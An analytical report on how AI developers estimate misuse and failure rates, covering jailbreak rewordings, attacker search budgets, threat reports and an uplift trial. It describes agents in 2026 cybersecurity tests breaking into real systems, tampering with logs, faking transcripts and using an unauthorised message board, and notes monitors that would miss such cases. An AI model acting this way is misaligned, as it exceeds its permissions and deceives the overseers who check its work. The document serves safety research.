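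### Which queries the estimates describe

All these methods assume that the researchers' queries represent the ones people will send in future.

| Study | What varies | Source of the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Mainly the query | A language model told to write risky requests |
| Angell and colleagues | The reply to a fixed query | A benchmark of harmful requests |
| Liu and colleagues | The reply to a fixed query | Selected story openings and benchmark requests |
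| Eshra and colleagues | The prompt | Random numbers turned into tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | The conversation | Ordinary and hostile users in an assumed ratio |

None of these sources is a random sample of real traffic. Jones and colleagues drew their evaluation and "deployment" queries from the same generator, so they tested the method on a larger number of queries but not on different kinds of queries. They suggest that developers use past queries or a small trial release, but acknowledge that people may use models in new ways as capabilities change. Past queries would also have the gaps described earlier, such as missing private chats and users who opted out.

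Small changes in wording can affect the rate of harmful replies as much as a change of topic. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewrite. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but in ordinary sampling, the rewrites with the highest estimates did produce harmful replies sooner.

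If people used all 26 wordings equally often, and the other 24 rewrites were as safe as the original, the average risk would be about 0.7%, roughly 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording alone. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a very poor estimate of the average risk across all the ways people ask the same question.

Angell and colleagues used their estimates to predict the highest risk among unseen queries, with good results. They split the 7,725 rewrites at random, using 30% to make the prediction and the rest to test it. Rewrites of the same request usually end up on both sides of such a split, so the test shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but not the risk of requests on subjects missing from the evaluation set.

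A company could combine these methods with its logs by weighting the failure rate for each kind of query by that kind's share of traffic. Importance sampling can make the estimated failure rates more precise, but any error in the shares carries over to the result. If a model fails in 10% of dangerous contexts, and those contexts could make up anything from 1 in a million conversations to 1 in 10,000, the overall rate could be anything from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. A company should report that whole range, even if it knows the 10% precisely.

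### Attackers who search for failures

For accidental harm, the average rate is the right quantity, because multiplying it by the number of conversations gives the expected number of failures. But an attacker can change the wording after every refusal and keep using whatever works, so the risk from attackers depends on how much effort it takes to find one successful prompt, not on the average rate.

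Someone who sent Phi-4 the original wording of the request 26 times would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of getting a harmful reply. Someone who sent the original and each rewrite once would have a chance of at least 19%, although the rewrites weren't attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. If the attacker then noticed which wording worked and sent it ten more times, the chance of at least one further harmful reply would be about 88%.

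An attacker can also publish a successful prompt. Wording that appeared in one conversation in a billion last month could then appear thousands of times a day, and last month's log would contain no sign of the coming increase. Jones and colleagues simulated only attackers who don't adapt, and they note that real attackers may adjust their queries in response to the model.

Companies therefore also hire people, or use other models, to search for failures. A successful search proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often it would occur in normal use. As Jones and colleagues point out, searching can turn up failures too rare to matter and can miss serious ones by looking in the wrong place. An unsuccessful search doesn't bound the failure rate the way the rule of three does, because the attempts aren't a random sample of what other attackers would try.

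A more useful measure for deliberate misuse is the chance that an attacker succeeds within a stated budget, such as 1,000 messages or a week's work by an expert. Companies can estimate this by giving many independent testers the same budget and counting how many succeed. If none of 30 testers succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10%, but only for attackers with similar skills, tools and persistence. People who volunteer or are paid to test a model may differ from real attackers in all three.

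## What logs show about misuse and dangerous capability

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts involved in covert propaganda, one run from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* is one of a series of threat reports describing misuse the company has found and stopped. Anthropic and Google publish similar reports. These reports are good evidence that people misuse AI models, but weaker evidence of how common misuse is, because companies find only some cases and publish only some of those. Like the transcripts of developers' work, they also can't show uplift, because they don't record what the same people would have done without AI.

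### Cases in the 2026 threat reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. One group, which Anthropic believes has ties to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic could see Claude carrying out parts of these break-ins. As with capability, one well-documented case is enough to show that serious misuse occurs.

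The people in a log may still exaggerate. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Operatives also said that news outlets had picked up their false stories. Anyone reporting to a boss has a reason to overstate success, so these records are better evidence of what the operators tried to do than of what they achieved.

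Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. It also reports that in most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack instead of just answering questions. That may be a real trend, but selecting for novelty would produce the same result even if most misuse were still simple. Someone who asked Claude to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email would probably not appear in the report.

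For the same reason, the number of published cases doesn't measure how often misuse happens. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts in June, and the October report described two more, but this doesn't mean the amount of propaganda stayed the same.

### Why counts of banned accounts don't measure misuse

A count of banned accounts looks more like a measurement, but it depends on how hard the company searches. Suppose M people misuse a product, the company catches a share d of them, and each person caught has an average of a accounts. If the company also bans F innocent accounts by mistake, then

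banned accounts = M × d × a + F

Any of these four quantities can change the total. In the following made-up example, everyone has one account and there are no mistakes.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| People misusing the product | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share the company catches | 20% | 50% |
| Accounts banned | 200 | 400 |

Misuse falls by a fifth, but bans double because the company has become better at finding it. An outsider who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that misuse had risen.

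Better detection can also produce more bans per person. Suppose each person misusing the model opens a new account after every ban until one goes undetected. If the company catches each account with probability d, it bans an average of d/(1 − d) accounts per person. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 80% would raise that average from one to four, quadrupling total bans with no change in the number of people.

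The number of accounts per person can vary widely. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to "distil" its model (use its answers to train another model). The article calls them 15,000 users, but a much smaller group could control that many accounts. If OpenAI included them in a yearly total, this one campaign could outweigh every other kind of misuse.

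The owner of an account used for misuse may be a victim. Anthropic found that one criminal used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The company was itself an earlier target, so counting it as a misuser would be wrong.

A company could get a better estimate of misuse by checking a random sample of unflagged accounts. Suppose its systems flag 1,000 of a million accounts, and investigators confirm misuse in 900. The investigators also check 10,000 of the other 999,000 accounts and find misuse in five. This suggests that the systems missed about 500 accounts and that the true total is about 1,400. Because five is a small count, the number of missed accounts could plausibly be from about 160 to 1,170.

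If the company repeated this check every year with the same definition of misuse, it could tell a rise in misuse from a rise in detection. But people would have to examine thousands of mostly innocent accounts, which raises privacy concerns. They could also miss an operation spread across accounts that each look harmless.

### Misuse on other companies' models and downloaded ones

Even a perfect count of misuse in one developer's logs would cover only that developer's products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that hostile groups seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Each developer then sees only part of that work, which may look harmless by itself.

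Misuse of downloaded models may leave no record with any developer. If someone runs a model on their own computer, its developer doesn't see the requests or replies and can't ban the user. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to 'Enhance All Stages' of Malicious Attacks* summarises a Google report from November 2025 on at least five families of malicious software that use AI models, including Gemini and Qwen2.5-Coder. Google can search its own records for the requests to Gemini, but Qwen2.5-Coder can be downloaded, so its developer may have no record of the requests. A company that hosts the model for others might have one.

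Stricter safeguards can reduce recorded misuse by moving it elsewhere. If 300 of 1,000 people who misuse a chatbot switch to misusing a downloaded model, the chatbot's logs will show 30% fewer people misusing it, but the total across both models will stay the same. The safeguards may still do some good if the downloaded model is less capable, but the chatbot's logs can't show that benefit.

Investigations that begin with the victim can find some of this missing activity. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combined evidence from Gemini with break-in investigations by Mandiant, Google's security firm. The November edition covers misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools. Break-in investigations have their own selection bias because they include only victims who noticed a break-in and sought help. An attacker's use of AI may also leave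 no trace on the victim's computers.

Researchers can use two incomplete sources to estimate how many operations misused a model. Suppose investigators of break-ins identify 100 operations that used a company's model, and the company had already caught 40 of them. That suggests the company catches about 40%, so if it caught 400 in total, the true number would be about 1,000. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that the two sources find operations independently. If both tend to find the large and careless ones, the estimate will be too low.

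### What a blocked request can't show

When a safeguard makes a model refuse a request, the log still shows what the user wanted, but not how well the model could have helped. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. OpenAI still learned the user's aim from the request, and learned about a much wider set of operations from status reports the same user had asked ChatGPT to edit. It did not learn how useful the plan would have been if ChatGPT had written it.

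The requests that get past a safeguard are a poor guide to those it blocks. Suppose a company blocks 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and its model answers the other 50. Experts judge that five of those answers, or 10%, would help someone cause harm. If the model had answered the blocked requests too, the share among them might have been higher, because the safeguard probably catches the most explicit requests. But it could have been lower if the 50 came from unusually skilled users.

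The company could fill part of this gap by running the blocked requests on a copy of the model without safeguards, in a secure setting, and having experts judge the answers. This would show how much help the model could give in one reply, but not what the user would have asked next or whether they could have acted on the answer.

The lack of recorded hacking on Anthropic's strongest models is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The only misuse Anthropic reports on its Fable or Mythos models is one case of illicit distillation. It found no malicious hacking with them, and says their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking tasks. The safeguards are a plausible explanation, but the models were also newer, and Anthropic may have missed some cases. Even if the safeguards fully explain the lack of hacking, it doesn't show what an attacker could do with a stolen copy that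 lacked them.

### Testers who look like attackers

Security researchers and companies often test models with requests that resemble real misuse. This is a particular problem for Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which examined 998,481 tool calls from its API. Claude rated each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the ratings for groups of similar calls. These are some of the riskiest groups it lists:

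| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responding to fires | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Anthropic's method doesn't separate real actions from evaluations, but Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest groups of calls are security evaluations. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reasonably asks how Anthropic can know this if it can't tell the two apart. Even a group that is mostly tests could contain a few real attacks.

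When testers produce most of the risky traffic, changes in the total mainly reflect changes in the amount of testing. Suppose 900 of 1,000 risky calls come from testers and 100 from attackers. Doubling the testing would raise the total by 90%, while doubling the attacks would raise it by only 10%. Anthropic could reduce this problem by asking security testers to register their accounts, verifying who they are, and reporting their traffic separately.

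The study's overall figures are more reassuring. About 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% of calls seemed to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. The figure doesn't measure harm, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer.

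The 73% is an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Harder tasks also tended to get less oversight, with human involvement at 67% for complex tasks and 87% for the simplest ones.

Averaging risk over groups can hide dangerous actions in the same way. If 50 calls in a group of 1,000 had the maximum risk score of 10 and the rest scored 1, the group's average would be only 1.45. Anthropic also excluded groups with too few calls or customers, so a rare and dangerous use might not appear. The figures describe typical API traffic well enough, but they don't put an upper bound on the risk of individual calls.

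### Judging uplift from case reports

In its September threat report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, and looks for gains in speed, scale and depth. The logs contain good evidence of speed. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from first access to bulk data theft at one software company in only hours. But the logs don't show how long they would have taken without Claude, and ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it had such help.

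Anthropic judges that, a year earlier, campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators. This is plausible, especially for one operation in which AI agents did nearly all the work. But the share of the work AI did doesn't show how much of the harm it caused, because without AI some attackers might have hired help, used existing software or chosen fewer targets. Anthropic also selected notable cases, so its report probably leaves out many people who tried to use Claude for crime and gained little.

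OpenAI's Russian case shows how a major operation can use AI without depending much on it. OpenAI rated the operation's impact as Category 5, the first time it had disrupted one at that level, but in most cases it didn't see the operators using its models to create campaign content. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the published material appeared to be original research by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. The operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but the severity of the operation doesn't measure how much ChatGPT contributed.

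### A controlled trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift directly by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

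Participants with AI access could use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without the classifiers that screen for dangerous biology requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
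| Completed the cell culture task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Completed it, among regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

On the main outcome, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices would succeed without AI, that interval corresponds to between 1.6% and about 17% succeeding with it. The trial therefore found no significant uplift, but it didn't rule out a substantial one. There were only nine successes in total, and two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

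Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers also combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

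The cell culture task shows why a log needs a comparison group. Of the 77 people with AI, 53 completed the task, but so did 55% of the people without AI. At that rate, about 43 of the 77 would have succeeded without AI, and the other ten or so successes could be due to chance. An analyst who had only the chat logs of the AI group would see 53 successes, many with detailed advice from a model, and might credit AI with all of them.

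The difference was statistically significant only when Hong and colleagues limited the analysis to people who had attended regularly. This can introduce survivorship bias if AI affected who stayed. The analysis excluded 13 people from one group and 12 from the other, so there is little sign of that bias, but comparing everyone originally assigned is still safer.

The trial can't show how much later models help. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 only on day 35, and both models are now old. People have also had more practice with AI since then. During the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although many laboratory problems are visible. More skilled users might have gained more from the same models, though people who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to complete the cell culture task.

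The trial also cannot show how much AI helps experts, because Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Experts might gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and recognise wrong answers, but they need less help with the basics. The trial supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

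AI could also increase harm by encouraging more people to attempt something dangerous. Suppose 100 people would try without AI, and 5% would succeed. If AI drew in 200 more people of similar ability, there would be 15 successes instead of five, even if it didn't improve anyone's chances. A trial can't detect this because researchers recruit the participants and give them the tasks. A company's logs might show the increase in attempts, if the company could tell a real increase from an improvement in its own detection.

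### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Some of the clearest evidence of danger in 2026 came from AI companies' own tests rather than from customer traffic. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, and their main goal seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

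Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary of the report that the agents tried to tamper with logs. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. Researchers who study customer logs usually assume that the log accurately records what the model did, but with capable agents they may need to check this.

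OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had also entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had found a fourth case by September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model connected. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

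These incidents also show how much a count depends on the search. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other cases as serious. A count made in June would have been zero, even though the stored records already contained at least one incident.

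The four incidents involved seven runs, because one consisted of four attempts at the same test. The rate of such behaviour depends almost entirely on which runs the analyst includes:

| Runs included | Share with a serious incident |
|---|---|
| First scan, of cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 6 of 141,000, or about 4 in 100,000 |
| Second scan, of many kinds of tests and training | 7 of 481 million, or about 1.5 in 100 million |
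| Later simulation of one incident, with Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% |

None of these figures is the rate for customers. The 80% comes from a situation that Anthropic designed to provoke the behaviour. In the same simulation, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time. The 1.5 in 100 million includes many transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to attack anyone. As with other rare failures, a forecast for customers would also need an estimate of how often customers create dangerous situations.

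Anthropic believes that this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where people don't tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its safeguards are active. That judgement is reasonable, but it isn't a measured rate. Similar behaviour has also occurred without the configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

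Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated that misbehaviour could be this severe. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no intended solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. Evaluators can include only the situations they think of, so fixed tests can miss hazards, just as customer logs do. Anthropic has since added such exercises, but says that building evaluations that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

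Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. A search of customer logs with these after-the-fact monitors could miss similar cases, so finding none would be weaker evidence of safety than one would expect from the number of transcripts searched.

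### What logs reveal that tests miss

Logs can sometimes show whom misuse is harming, which tests can't do because they have no real victims unless something goes wrong. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic could use its records to stop the activity, improve its safeguards and share information with the authorities without estimating how common such attacks are.

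Logs also contain uses that evaluators might never think to test. An evaluation for propaganda would probably ask a model to write false articles or social media posts. It might not include routine status reports to a superior, but OpenAI learned about the Russian operation from such reports. Anthropic similarly argues that companies need to monitor agents after release because they can't learn from tests alone how people supervise agents or what work people give them.

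A clean log is more reassuring about some harms than others. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) considered monitoring data together with capability tests and audits of the model's behaviour. It found this evidence strongly reassuring about harms that would require the model to work reliably for a long time without detection, but less so about harms from a single action.

A longer operation gives monitors more chances to detect it. If a monitor has a 5% chance of detecting any one harmful action, it has a 99.4% chance of detecting at least one of 100 such actions. But this calculation assumes that each detection is independent of the others, and one blind spot in the monitor could hide all 100.
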